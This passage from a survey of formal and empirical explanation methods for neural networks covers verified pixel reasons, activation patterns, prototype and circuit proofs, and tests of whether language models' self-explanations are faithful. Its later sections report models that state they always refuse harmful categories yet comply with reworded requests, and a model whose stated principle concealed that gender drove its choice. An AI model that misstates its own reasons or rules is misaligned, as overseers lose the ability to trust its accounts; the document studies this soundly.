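Two systems from 2026 prove the stronger claim, in which the free features can take any value in their ranges. The program in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, which calls an exact solver only when intervals are inconclusive, cut the time per explanation by up to 89%, with the greatest reductions on larger networks.

*Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) divides the domain into slices and simplifies the network within each. For example, unit h₂ in the small network from the last section outputs x₁ + x₃ − 1, or zero if that is negative. If x₁ is at least 0.6 and x₃ can be anything from 0 to 1, the solver has to consider both cases. In the slice where x₃ is at least 0.5, x₁ + x₃ − 1 is at least 0.1, so the solver can ignore the zero case. A reason has to hold in every slice, so the solver has more problems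 to solve, but some are easier.

With up to three slices, this cut the time by about 40% on some data sets with deeper networks. On smaller networks, handling the extra slices often took more time than it saved. Even with these savings, the number of cases can still double with every added unit.

### When the verifier runs out of time

VeriX limits each Marabou check to 300 seconds. If a check times out, VeriX keeps the pixel fixed, so the reason is still sufficient but may not be minimal. Stopping the whole search early and leaving every untested pixel fixed has the same effect.

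Wu and colleagues tested a weaker check by replacing the exact search with bounds alone. The average reason for a digit grew from 181 pixels to 331, while the time fell from 175 seconds to 106. For traffic signs, the average reason grew only from 357 pixels to 385, and the time hardly changed. The ε for traffic signs was ten times smaller, so bounds alone were often enough for a proof.

Bounds also let VeriX handle much larger networks. With ε at 3%, it explained a digit network with 50,960 ReLUs in about half an hour per picture and a traffic-sign network with 106,416 ReLUs in 2.4 hours.

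A long reason can therefore mean that the network uses much of the picture, or only that the verifier could not prove otherwise. Telling these apart requires counting how many pixels stayed fixed because of a counterexample and how many because of a timeout.

### What a proved reason looks like

A proved reason for an image is a set of pixels, which the systems display as a coloured mask. For a handwritten "2", VeriX marks parts of the black background as well as the pen stroke. If the background pixels to the left and in the middle were white, the digit could be a "0" or a "3", so the network's answer depends on their being black. For each pixel in the reason, VeriX can show a counterexample in which changing that pixel and the free pixels changes the label.

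The masks depend on the network as well as the picture. They tend to scatter across the background on fully connected digit networks and to be more compact on convolutional ones. For traffic signs, they mostly stay within the sign, for example on the arrow of "keep right". *Explaining, Fast and Slow* compared its masks with outlines people had drawn around the signs, and found that 93% of the marked pixels fell inside, against 60% for Anchor.

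VeriX's masks for aircraft taxiing mark the centre line and, in some pictures, an empty region at the bottom. Wu and colleagues think the network checks that this region contains no line.

These results do not show that people can use the masks. The papers on VeriX, VeriX+, FAME and the merging method compare reasons mainly by length and computing time, and Wu and colleagues leave the question of whether the reasons are useful to people for future work. There is good reason to doubt that they are, because a mask over 181 pixels looks like a statement about the shape of a digit, but the proof covers only near-copies of one picture, not another person's "2".

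### Length as a warning sign

The length of a reason may be useful even without looking at the mask. On the fully connected digit network, Wu and colleagues found that reasons averaged 177 pixels for correct answers and 399 for wrong ones. A likely cause is that wrong labels tend to score only slightly higher than the alternatives, which leaves little room for pixels to change, so the program can free fewer of them.

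To test whether the length of a reason could help flag wrong answers, researchers collected 500 correct and 500 wrong answers for digits and the same for traffic signs. They trained a simple classifier on the length of each reason and the network's confidence. On new cases, it told right answers from wrong ones 82% of the time for digits and 73% for traffic signs. Length alone worked about as well as confidence alone.

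These rates come from samples in which half of the answers were wrong. Suppose a network is right 94% of the time, and the alarm flags 82% of its errors and 18% of its correct answers. Out of 1,000 pictures, it would flag about 49 errors and 169 correct answers, so more than three quarters of the alarms would be false.

The length of a reason worked better for detecting images that weren't digits. The researchers gave photographs and traffic signs to a digit network, which still had to label them as digits. A randomly chosen traffic sign has a longer reason than a randomly chosen real digit about 98% of the time, and a randomly chosen photograph does 93% of the time. Length distinguished both kinds of image from digits better than the network's confidence did. But traffic signs are easy to tell from digits, and the network's confidence is available immediately, while VeriX+ takes about 42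 seconds to find a reason on the same kind of network.

### Training networks that are easier to explain

A designer can change the network instead of improving the verifier. Wu and colleagues trained a second copy of their digit network partly on adversarial examples. The copy was slightly less accurate on ordinary digits (92.9%, compared with 93.8% for the original), but its reasons for correct answers were smaller, at 128 pixels rather than 177. For 52% of the digits it labelled correctly, no change within ε could alter the label, compared with 4% for the original network.

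*Explaining, Fast and Slow* also lists self-explaining networks, such as the business-process networks described earlier, as a way to reduce computation. These networks produce reasons without proof, but a verifier could check a proposed reason with one query per rival label, whereas building a minimal reason takes many rounds of such queries. If the check fails, the program can add features to the reason until it holds.

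### What the proof assumes

VeriX's guarantee depends on the verifier being sound, but verifiers are large programs and can have bugs. To confirm that no counterexample exists, a user has to either trust the verifier or check a detailed record of its proof.

These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the computer cannot store 100,000,001 at that precision. Subtracting first gives 1. A network adds up thousands of products, and different hardware may add them in a different order. Rounding will not change the label if the proof shows that its score is highest by a clear margin, but the real program may give another label if the margin is smaller than the rounding error.

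A proof also applies only to the exact weights that the verifier received, so it no longer holds if someone retrains or compresses the network. It covers changes to the network's input, which may differ from what the camera recorded. In the taxiing system, another program crops each picture and shrinks it to 27 by 54 grey pixels before passing it to the network. The proof covers small changes to those 1,458 pixels, and someone has to work out separately which changes on the taxiway would produce them.

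### The distance to language models

These are some of the networks in order of size:

| Network | System | Weights (approximate) | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | VeriX | 8,000 | 5% |
| Photographs, ResNet-2B | FAME | Just over 100,000 | 0.8% |
| Digits, larger convolutional | VeriX with bounds only | 310,000 | 3% |
| Photographs, convolutional | Merging units | 4.2 million | 0.1% |

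Yu, Liu and Zhang used their faster form of Anchor to explain a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, about 1,900 times as many as the last network in the table. The leading language models are larger still. If the time per reason grew only in proportion to the number of weights, the 1,181 seconds for one photograph would become about 26 days for a single word of Llama 3's output. This estimate is optimistic, because the worst-case time for exact checking grows much faster than the number of weights.

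Some obstacles would remain even with faster computers. Bounds get looser with each layer, which is why a single round of FAME freed so few pixels on ResNet-2B. On a much deeper network, the bounds could become too loose to free anything. The program would then return the complete input as the reason, which is correct but useless. Language models also multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, so the exact methods for ReLU networks do not apply directly.

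*Explaining, Fast and Slow* tested one network that processes language, a small classifier for medical safety. It found reasons in less than a second, with about seven fixed features on average. However, it allowed changes to a list of numbers that represents the sentence, so the proof does not show which words could change without affecting the label.

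## Reasons stated in concepts, neurons or circuits

A mask over 181 pixels can be a proved reason, but people give reasons in terms of concepts. They say that a network labelled a photograph "cat" because the animal has whiskers. A verifier can check this only if someone writes "has whiskers" as a condition on pixel values, and nobody knows how to do that. Whiskers can be pale lines on dark fur or dark lines against a window, at any size and anywhere in the picture. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that writing such a definition by hand is no easier than programming the classifier by hand.

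The usual solution is to look for the concept inside the network. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) treats an image classifier as two parts. An *encoder* turns the pixels into a list of numbers called a *representation*, and a *head* computes the label from that list. A verifier can work with conditions on these numbers, so if some condition Q holds for photographs with whiskers, the verifier can use Q in place of "has whiskers".

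### Two claims instead of one

Let P be "the photograph shows whiskers", and call Q the signal. The reason now consists of two claims:

1. Whenever the signal is present, the label is "cat": for every x in D, Q(x) → f(x) = "cat".
2. The signal is present exactly when the photograph shows whiskers: for every x in D, Q(x) ↔ P(x).

Together they imply that every photograph in D with whiskers gets the label "cat". This conclusion needs only half of the second claim, that whiskers always produce the signal. The other half, that only whiskers produce it, affects whether "whiskers" is the right word for what the network detects. If dry grass also produces the signal, every photograph with whiskers still gets "cat", but the network is responding to something broader than whiskers.

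The first claim is about numbers, so a verifier can prove it. The second depends on what people see in a photograph, and the evidence for it is usually a set of labelled examples. Suppose the signal is present in 970 of 1,000 photographs that people have marked as showing whiskers. If the first claim is proved, the classifier must label at least 97% of these photographs "cat". Running the classifier on them and counting the labels would show the same thing. The proof is still useful for new photographs, because the classifier is certain to label a photograph "cat" if a program finds the signal in it.

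The second claim is also false for any domain that includes adversarial examples, if an invisible change can remove the signal but leave the whiskers.

The signal also can't be a restatement of the network's decision, such as "the score for 'cat' is the highest", because that would make the first claim trivial.

### Which units are on

A ReLU is *on* if its output is positive and *off* if its output is zero. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, look for *activation patterns*, which are lists of units that must be on or off, that guarantee a certain output. Their example is a network with two inputs and two layers of two units:

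- n₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- n₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- m₁ = ReLU(0.5n₁ − 0.2n₂)
- m₂ = ReLU(0.1n₂ − 0.5n₁)

The score for class 1 is m₁ − m₂, and the score for class 2 is m₂ − m₁. If n₁ is on and n₂ is off, then m₁ is 0.5n₁, which is positive, and m₂ is 0, so the label is class 1. This pattern corresponds to inputs where x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.

The pattern "m₁ on, m₂ off" in the second layer also guarantees class 1. If both inputs range from −1 to 1, it covers 43% of the feature space, compared with 25% for the first pattern. Patterns in later layers tend to cover more, but Gopinath and colleagues warn that a layer too close to the output gives an uninteresting result.

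The researchers tested the method on a network from ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Every input that matched one pattern in the fifth of the network's six hidden layers was meant to get the advice "clear of conflict". The pattern matched 109,417 of 384,221 recorded inputs, or 28%. The solver could prove this guarantee only after the researchers strengthened the pattern to constrain 48 of the layer's 50 units, so the proved version covers at most 28% of the recorded inputs.

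In the same study, Gopinath and colleagues proved both claims for one case, in which the other aircraft is far away and very slow, the drone is fast, and the advice should be "clear of conflict". Every such input produces the strengthened pattern, and the pattern guarantees the advice. The two proofs took 7 minutes together, while a direct proof took 31. The researchers could prove that these inputs produce the pattern because the network's inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so "far away" is a range of numbers.

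The early results on images were more modest. For a handwritten-digit recognition network with ten layers of ten units, the patterns that fixed units from the first layer onwards matched between 1 and 3,904 of the 60,000 training images.

### One pattern for a whole class

Geng and colleagues looked for a single pattern that most images of a digit share. They ran the training images of that digit through the network and recorded how often each unit was on. At a threshold of 99%, the pattern requires a unit to be on if it was on for at least 99% of these images, and off if it was on for at most 1%. All other units can be on or off.

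These are the results for the digit 1, which has 1,135 test images:

| Threshold | Images of a 1 that follow the pattern | Other test images that follow it | Does the pattern guarantee the label "1"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,124 | 8 | No |
| 99% | 959 | 0 | Yes |
| 95% | 456 | 0 | Yes |
| 90% | 126 | 0 | Yes |

Marabou proved the guarantee at the 99% threshold for every possible input. The guarantees in the last two rows follow from it, because lower thresholds constrain more units, so any input that follows their patterns also follows the 99% pattern.

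In 2023, a proof covered 84% of the test images of the digit 1, though people write that digit more uniformly than the others. Proofs for small balls around the training images would have covered none of them, because two images of the same digit always differ in at least one pixel by more than 5%, the usual size of such a ball. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, Geng and colleagues needed both a pattern and a ball around one picture. With pixels free to change by 12%, they succeeded for three of seven pictures, and they checked only one rival label for each.

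Geng and colleagues suggest that the 99% pattern could serve as a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. The pattern is a sufficient condition for the network's label, but 176 test images of a 1 don't follow it, so it is not a definition in the usual sense. One test image follows the looser pattern for 1 although the data set labels it 7. Geng and colleagues think the data set is wrong and that a person would read the image as a 1. They may well be right, but a verifier can't determine which label is correct.

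A guarantee needs fewer units than these patterns contain. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that frees one unit at a time and keeps it free if Marabou can still prove the label, just as other programs shrink a list of features. For one type of encounter in ACAS Xu, this raised the share of the "weak left" region that the proof covers from 26% to 32%. Balls around three reference points covered 4%. The researchers also applied the idea to VGG-19, a much larger image network, but a proof was infeasible there, so they estimated the essential units from adversarial examples.

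*BernBRS* (2026) also uses such patterns, but limits each unit to an interval instead of marking it on or off, and splits any pattern it cannot decide. It then returns a region where every input is guaranteed to reach a target output, and a larger region that contains all the inputs that reach it.

A pattern that lists several hundred units is no easier to understand than a mask of pixels, and Geng and colleagues leave interpreting the individual units to future work.

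### "This looks like that"

A prototype network explains its decisions with pictures. The original design, ProtoPNet, stores representations of patches from training images. It scores how closely any part of a new image matches each of these representations, called *prototypes*. It multiplies these scores by fixed weights and adds them up for each label. It then shows the prototypes with the highest scores as its explanation.

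Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, show with an invented example how such an explanation can fail. A network with five prototypes distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins:

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score in image A | Score in image B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
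| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total for emperor** | | | 47 | **137** |
| **Total for royal** | | | **115** | 115 |

If the network shows only its best match, the explanation for both images is "royal beak, with a score of 8", even though the network labels image A "royal penguin" and image B "emperor penguin".

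Soria and colleagues propose *abductive latent explanations* instead. Each is a condition on the representation, and every image that satisfies it gets the same label. The simplest kind lists scores from the highest down until the label is certain, given that no unlisted score can be higher than the last one listed.

For image A, the scores of 8 for the royal beak and 3 for the emperor neck patch are enough to guarantee "royal". Every other score is then between 0 and 3. In the case most favourable to "emperor", the emperor beak and the black back both score 3 and the royal crest scores 0, but the totals are still 95 for royal and 81 for emperor. The neck patch counts towards "emperor", but it belongs in the reason for "royal" because listing it limits all the remaining scores to at most 3.

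Two other methods use distances between representations. If a patch is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from a second, then the patch's distance from the second must be between 4 and 6. A program can therefore bound many scores after measuring a few, without a solver.

ProtoPNet has typically explained a decision by showing about ten prototypes. Soria and colleagues trained it on seven data sets and found that, on six of them, guaranteeing the decision required more than ten scores on average, including 25 for car models and 239 for bird species. They conclude that nearly all of the original explanations are misleading. This may be slightly too strong, because their calculation allows any combination of scores within the limits, including some that no image produces. Some explanations with ten prototypes may therefore hold for every real image even though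 the method cannot prove it.

The length of an explanation depends a great deal on the network's design. *Beyond $L_2$* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to other prototype networks. For bird species, explanations needed 18 prototypes on average with PIP-Net and 314 with ProtoPNet, though the two networks were almost equally accurate (82.7% and 83.9%). The researchers attribute PIP-Net's shorter explanations to its weights, which are never negative and mostly zero, so few prototypes affect any given label.

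These proofs establish the first claim, from signal to label. The names in the penguin example are only there to help the reader, and the training procedure doesn't produce them. A user who sees a patch from a penguin's head has to guess whether the network matched the beak, its colour or the edge between the head and the snow. The 2025 paper lists this missing link to human concepts among its limitations.

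### Scores for named concepts

Other methods start with a named concept and look for how the network represents it. Many assume that a network represents a concept as a direction, so that the representation of a picture with stripes points more towards "stripes" than that of a picture without them. A well-known method by Kim and colleagues (2018) measures how sensitive a label's score is to the strength of a concept. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues object that this does not show whether the concept is necessary or sufficient for the label. For example, stripes may raise the score for "zebra" in every picture without being enough for that label in any of them.

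In a *concept bottleneck* network, one part learns from labelled examples to score each concept, and a second part computes the label from those scores alone. The second part is often just a weighted sum, so it is easy to prove that scores in a given range guarantee a label. A sufficient reason for the label "cat" might be "the score for whiskers is at least 0.7 and the score for pointed ears is at least 0.6". But this reason doesn't cover a photograph of a cat with clearly visible whiskers if the first part gives it a whisker score of 0.4. Developers can count such errors on labelled photographs to estimate the error rate for photographs of that kind, but this doesn't guarantee that the next one will be scored correctly.

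Labelling concepts by hand is slow. Mangal and colleagues avoid it with CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, which gives a picture and a fitting caption similar representations. They find the signal for "wheels" in three steps:

1. Write several captions that mention wheels, and average CLIP's representations of them. This gives a direction for "wheels".
2. Fit a linear map that turns the classifier's representation of a picture into CLIP's representation of the same picture, as closely as possible on a set of training images.
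3. Count a picture as having wheels if its mapped representation is closer in direction to "wheels" than to every concept on a list of irrelevant ones.

Developers can then state properties such as "if a picture has metal and wheels but no ears, the label is 'truck' or 'car'", and a program can check them on the representations without analysing the encoder. The result is exact for the signal as defined, but the signal may not match what people mean by "wheels". The match depends on the captions, CLIP, how well the map fits and which concepts are on the list. Mangal and colleagues test it statistically.

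They also describe properties that go in the other direction, from the label to the concepts, such as "whenever the label is 'truck', the signal for wheels is stronger than the signal for ears", and call them formal explanations. Such a property can reveal that a network assigns the label "truck" for a bad reason. But it is not a sufficient reason, because it does not imply that a picture with wheels gets the label "truck".

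Canizales and colleagues define minimal sufficient reasons made of concepts. A set of concepts is sufficient for a picture's label if the label stays the same no matter which other concepts a program erases from the picture's representation. For one picture of a ship, the concept "harbour" was sufficient by itself. Knowing this helps a developer, who may not want the network to recognize ships by their surroundings.

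The domain here consists only of altered versions of one picture's representation, so the result does not imply that other pictures of harbours get the label "ship". If one of 20 concepts stays fixed and each of the others can be kept or erased, there are 2¹⁹ = 524,288 versions to check. The researchers avoid checking them all by assuming that restoring an erased concept never turns the original label into another one. Under this assumption, they only need to erase all the other concepts at once and run the head once. They support the assumption with experiments rather than a proof, and they acknowledge that erasing one concept can change the strength of others in practice.

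One method describes how a network treats a whole group of pictures by counting how often each explanation occurs. A few short explanations accounted for most of the pictures in a group and also applied to new pictures that the network treated the same way. As with Anchor's rules, this shows that a reason is common, but the reason may have exceptions.

### Circuits that match the network

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to explain how the parts of a network produce its behaviour. They often look for a *circuit*, a small set of components that produces most of the network's behaviour on a task. To test a candidate circuit, they use *patching*, which means fixing the outputs of all other components, for example at zero, and comparing the circuit's scores with those of the complete network. Most methods compare the two on a sample of inputs.

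Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require a match on every input in a region Z, which consists of small balls around chosen inputs. If f_G(z) is the list of scores from the complete network and f_C(z) is the list from the circuit, the condition is

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z.

To check it, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verifier then tries to prove that the two lists of scores never differ by more than δ.

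They built circuits by removing one component at a time. One version of the program tested each removal on samples, and the other required a proof:

| Images | Sampled circuits that matched throughout the region | Components: sampled | Components: proved | Seconds: sampled | Seconds: proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 | 2,971 |
| Digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 | 612 |
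| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 | 991 |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 | 180 |

All of the proved circuits matched throughout the region, as their proofs guaranteed. On average, they needed only one to three more components than the circuits found without proof, which usually failed somewhere nearby. They also took longer to compute, about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second for the photographs.

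Fixing the other components at zero is questionable, since they may never all be zero when the network runs normally. Hadad and colleagues also test whether a circuit still matches the full network on the chosen inputs when the other components take any values that some input in the region could give them. Of the circuits found by fixing the other components at zero, between 38% and 58% passed this second test, depending on the data set.

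Shrinking a circuit is harder than shrinking a list of features. Suppose a network has three components whose outputs are b, a and a, each true or false, and its answer is "true" when an odd number of them are true. The two copies of a cancel out, so the answer is always b. Removing one copy of a changes the answer for some inputs, but removing both does not. A program that tries removing one component at a time would keep all three, although the one that outputs b is enough. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if a circuit has to pass both of their tests and the regions for the two tests meet certain conditions.

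Even a circuit that matches the network exactly is not a reason for a label. The small network used earlier has the score s = h₁ − 0.5h₂ − 0.15, where h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₃ − 1). When x₃ is 0, h₂ is always 0, so a circuit that contains only h₁ gives the same score as the network. But the network gives (1, 1, 0) label 1 and (1, 0, 0) label 0. The circuit is the same for both inputs because it is a part of the network, not a predicate. "The network uses h₁" is true of every input with x₃ = 0, so it cannot explain why (1, 1, 0) got label 1.

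To get a reason from a circuit, someone has to add a predicate P and a second proof. If the circuit's scores are always within δ of the network's, the second proof only has to show that whenever P holds, the circuit's score for y is more than 2δ above its score for any other label. The network's score for y can be at most δ lower than the circuit's, and its score for any other label at most δ higher, so y still has the highest score. In the example, δ is 0 and the predicate could be x₁ + x₂ > 1.15. The second proof may take much less computation than a proof for the whole network because the circuit is smaller. But it holds only in the region where the circuit and the network agree, which in these experiments contained only near-copies of the chosen pictures.

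## Reasons that language models give in words

A language model can give reasons without any extra tool. Suppose a lender uses one to assess loan applications, and it writes, "I rejected this application because the income is unstable." The reason is a predicate in ordinary language. A verifier cannot check it, because nobody can write "unstable income" as an exact condition on a text, and because the network is far larger than any that has been formally verified. People can still test the reason by changing the application and running the model again.

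### How to test a stated reason

The test has four steps, and each needs judgement:

1. Decide what the sentence claims. It could mean that the model rejects every application with an unstable income, or that the income was only part of the reason. Someone also has to decide what "unstable" covers. A freelancer's income may vary a lot and still double every year.
2. Find or write other applications with an unstable income, and vary everything else. If nobody thinks of an applicant with irregular earnings and large savings, the test may miss the case most likely to break the rule.
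3. Run the model on these applications. The tester has to choose the settings and the number of runs, because the same text can produce different answers.
4. Count the disagreements. Someone has to decide whether "approve with a guarantor" is a rejection, and whether a disputed case really had an unstable income.

Readers can disagree about which inputs even a simple explanation covers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that is asked whether a monkey would outlive a human, answers "no", and explains that monkeys live for about 20 years and humans for about 80. Some readers think this also shows how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since it could compare their lifespans too. Others think it doesn't, because the explanation mentions neither animal.

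To reduce such disagreements, Chen and colleagues asked readers whether the explanation, combined with common knowledge, logically entails an answer to the new question. For example, "omnivores can use chopsticks" entails that pigs can, because pigs are omnivores. A model that does not treat pigs as omnivores may answer that pigs can't use chopsticks without breaking its own rule, but the test still counts this as a failure. Chen and colleagues accept this because checking the model's knowledge for every question would take too long.

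### An explanation tested in thirty runs

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that looks for unusual answers from a language model and edits the prompt to find out what caused them. In one case, a user had asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain a program that contained the function randomNum(max, min). For the inputs 10 and 2, this function returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 runs.

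CHIVE's explanation is that the names "max" and "min" suggest the two ends of a range. These are the results of its experiments:

| Version of the prompt | Runs with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original, with "max" and "min" | 87% |
| The function alone, without the rest of the program | 93% |
| A comment added to explain what the two inputs do | 73% |
| Names changed to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
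| Names changed to "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Names changed to "a" and "min" | 17% |
| Names changed to "max" and "offset" | 7% |
| Names changed to "a" and "b" | 3% |

The explanation is useful because it correctly predicts that neutral names will almost eliminate the error. But the claim "whenever the names suggest a range, Gemma gets the range wrong" is false, since Gemma got the range right in 43% of runs with the names "upper" and "lower".

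Gemma gave the correct range in 4 of the 30 runs of the original prompt, so even that prompt does not always produce the error. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run cannot show whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because the same input can produce different answers. Karvonen and colleagues instead compare how often the behaviour occurs before and after an edit. They count an edit as having an effect if the rate changes by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it changes by at most 15.

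### Rules that models state about themselves

If the lender's model approves even one applicant whose income is clearly unstable, the claim that it always rejects such applicants is false. Testing cannot prove the claim in practice, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰⁰ texts of 200 words, too many to check. A sample can only give an upper limit on how common exceptions are among similar texts.

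Some rules that models state are explicitly universal. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four language models how they handle 45 categories of harmful request. If a model stated that it refuses all requests in a category C without exception, Mittal wrote this as

∀x ∈ C: refuse(x).

Mittal then sent the models requests from these categories in new conversations, without mentioning the rules. The whole study covers 47,496 responses. These are the results for the "always refuse" rules:

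| Model | Categories with an "always refuse" rule | Average agreement with these rules | Categories where the stated policy was too vague to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 32% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 26% | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 21% | 0 |
| o4-mini | 20 | 78% | 13 |

GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the harmful requests in their basic form, but only 23% of the reworded versions. A tester who used only the basic form would have thought the rules much more reliable than they were.

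The exact percentages are uncertain because a search for phrases such as "I cannot" classified most responses, and DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the four models tested, classified the unclear ones and the stated rules. But a single real exception disproves a universal rule, and classification errors are unlikely to account for nearly all of the thousands of violations.

### Measuring how well an explanation predicts

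Most studies of self-explanations use a less strict test than whether a rule has exceptions. *Counterfactual simulatability* is how well an explanation lets an observer predict the model's answers on changed inputs. Chen and colleagues were the first to measure it for free-text explanations. In their example, a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer that penguins can fly.

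Let S be the set of new questions for which the explanation entails an answer. Let h(x) be the answer a reader infers for question x, and f(x) the model's actual answer. Chen and colleagues define two measures:

- *Simulation precision* is the share of questions in S for which h(x) = f(x).
- *Simulation generality* is 1 minus the average similarity between two questions in S, so it is higher when the explanation applies to more varied questions.

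These measures resemble the precision and coverage of Anchor's rules, but here language models write the test questions and readers decide which ones the explanation covers. On average, more than 40% of the generated questions were not covered.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far weaker than current models, on yes-or-no questions that require several facts. The precision of their explanations was between 77% and 84%. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. It then answered that pork belly is not hard to find there.

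Explanations that readers rated as more plausible were no more likely to predict the model's answers. The correlation between plausibility ratings and precision was about 0.01. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to produce explanations people like may not make the explanations more precise.

A precision of 80% may sound high, but a reader might predict the answers almost as well without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore have the observer make each prediction twice, once with the explanation and once without. They define the *normalized simulatability gain* as

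(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

A gain of 100% means that the explanation corrects every wrong prediction. A negative gain means that it does more harm than good.

### A large gain from a rule with exceptions

An explanation can score well on this measure even if the rule it suggests is false. Suppose the lender's model assesses 200 applications, 100 of them from people with an unstable income. It rejects 90 of those 100 and 30 of the other 100. An observer who knows only that the model rejected one similar application might guess "reject" every time and be right for 120 of the 200, or 60%.

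Now the observer learns that the model gave "the income is unstable" as its reason, and predicts "reject" for unstable incomes and "approve" for the rest. These predictions are right in 90 + 70 = 160 cases, or 80%. The gain is (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 50%, but the model approved ten applications with an unstable income, and each is a counterexample to the rule that an unstable income leads to rejection.

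Nearly half of the correct predictions are for applications with a stable income, which the rule does not cover. Conversely, the reason "x equals v" has no exceptions in a deterministic classifier, but it does not help anyone predict the answer for another input.

Mayne and colleagues measured the gain for 18 models that were among the leading ones at the start of 2026 or belonged to the same families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They took questions from seven data sets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and paired each question with a real case from the same data set that differed in at most two features. This gave 7,000 pairs. Five language models, including some of the 18, made the predictions.

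The explanations of all 18 models helped. The gain ranged from 11% to 37%, which corresponds to 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. By subject, the gain ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because the models do not always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated how well an observer could do by knowing each model's most likely answer to every question. For Qwen3-32B, the highest possible gain was 78%, and the explanations achieved 36%. For Gemma-3-27B, these figures were 91% and 35%. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

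Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures" because the same number of people would die either way. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Both choices killed the four men, which suggests that gender affected the decision and the stated principle was not the whole reason.

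### What people gain from explanations

The observers in that study were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) included predictions by people as well. The study again used yes-or-no questions that require several facts to answer, and changed them in ways based on Paul Grice's principles of conversation. One kind replaces "all" with "some", so "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?" Others replace a word with a related one, add facts, or alter an assumption in the question. Three language models also wrote new questions without following these principles.

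Two language models first acted as observers. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 15. Part of this gain may come from answering more often, because the models were allowed to abstain when they had too little information to predict an answer.

The 28 people in the study had to guess every time. They predicted GPT-4's answers correctly 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them. That is 14 more correct answers out of 700, which could be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5 with explanations.

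Hong and Roth use an example from the participants' notes to illustrate how a persuasive detail in an explanation can turn a correct guess into a wrong one. The explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question.

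This is only one small study, and GPT-4 is an old model. But the study is a reason not to assume that people benefit as much as language models do.

### Reasons before and after the answer

A language model can write step-by-step reasoning before its answer, called a *chain of thought*, or a justification afterwards, called a *post-hoc explanation*, like the sentence about unstable income. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares both with feature attributions put into words, such as "the model mainly relies on the following sentence".

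They used 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about the same passage, and asked GPT-5-mini to predict the answers of three small models. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions:

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
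| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most influential evidence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word, quoted | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

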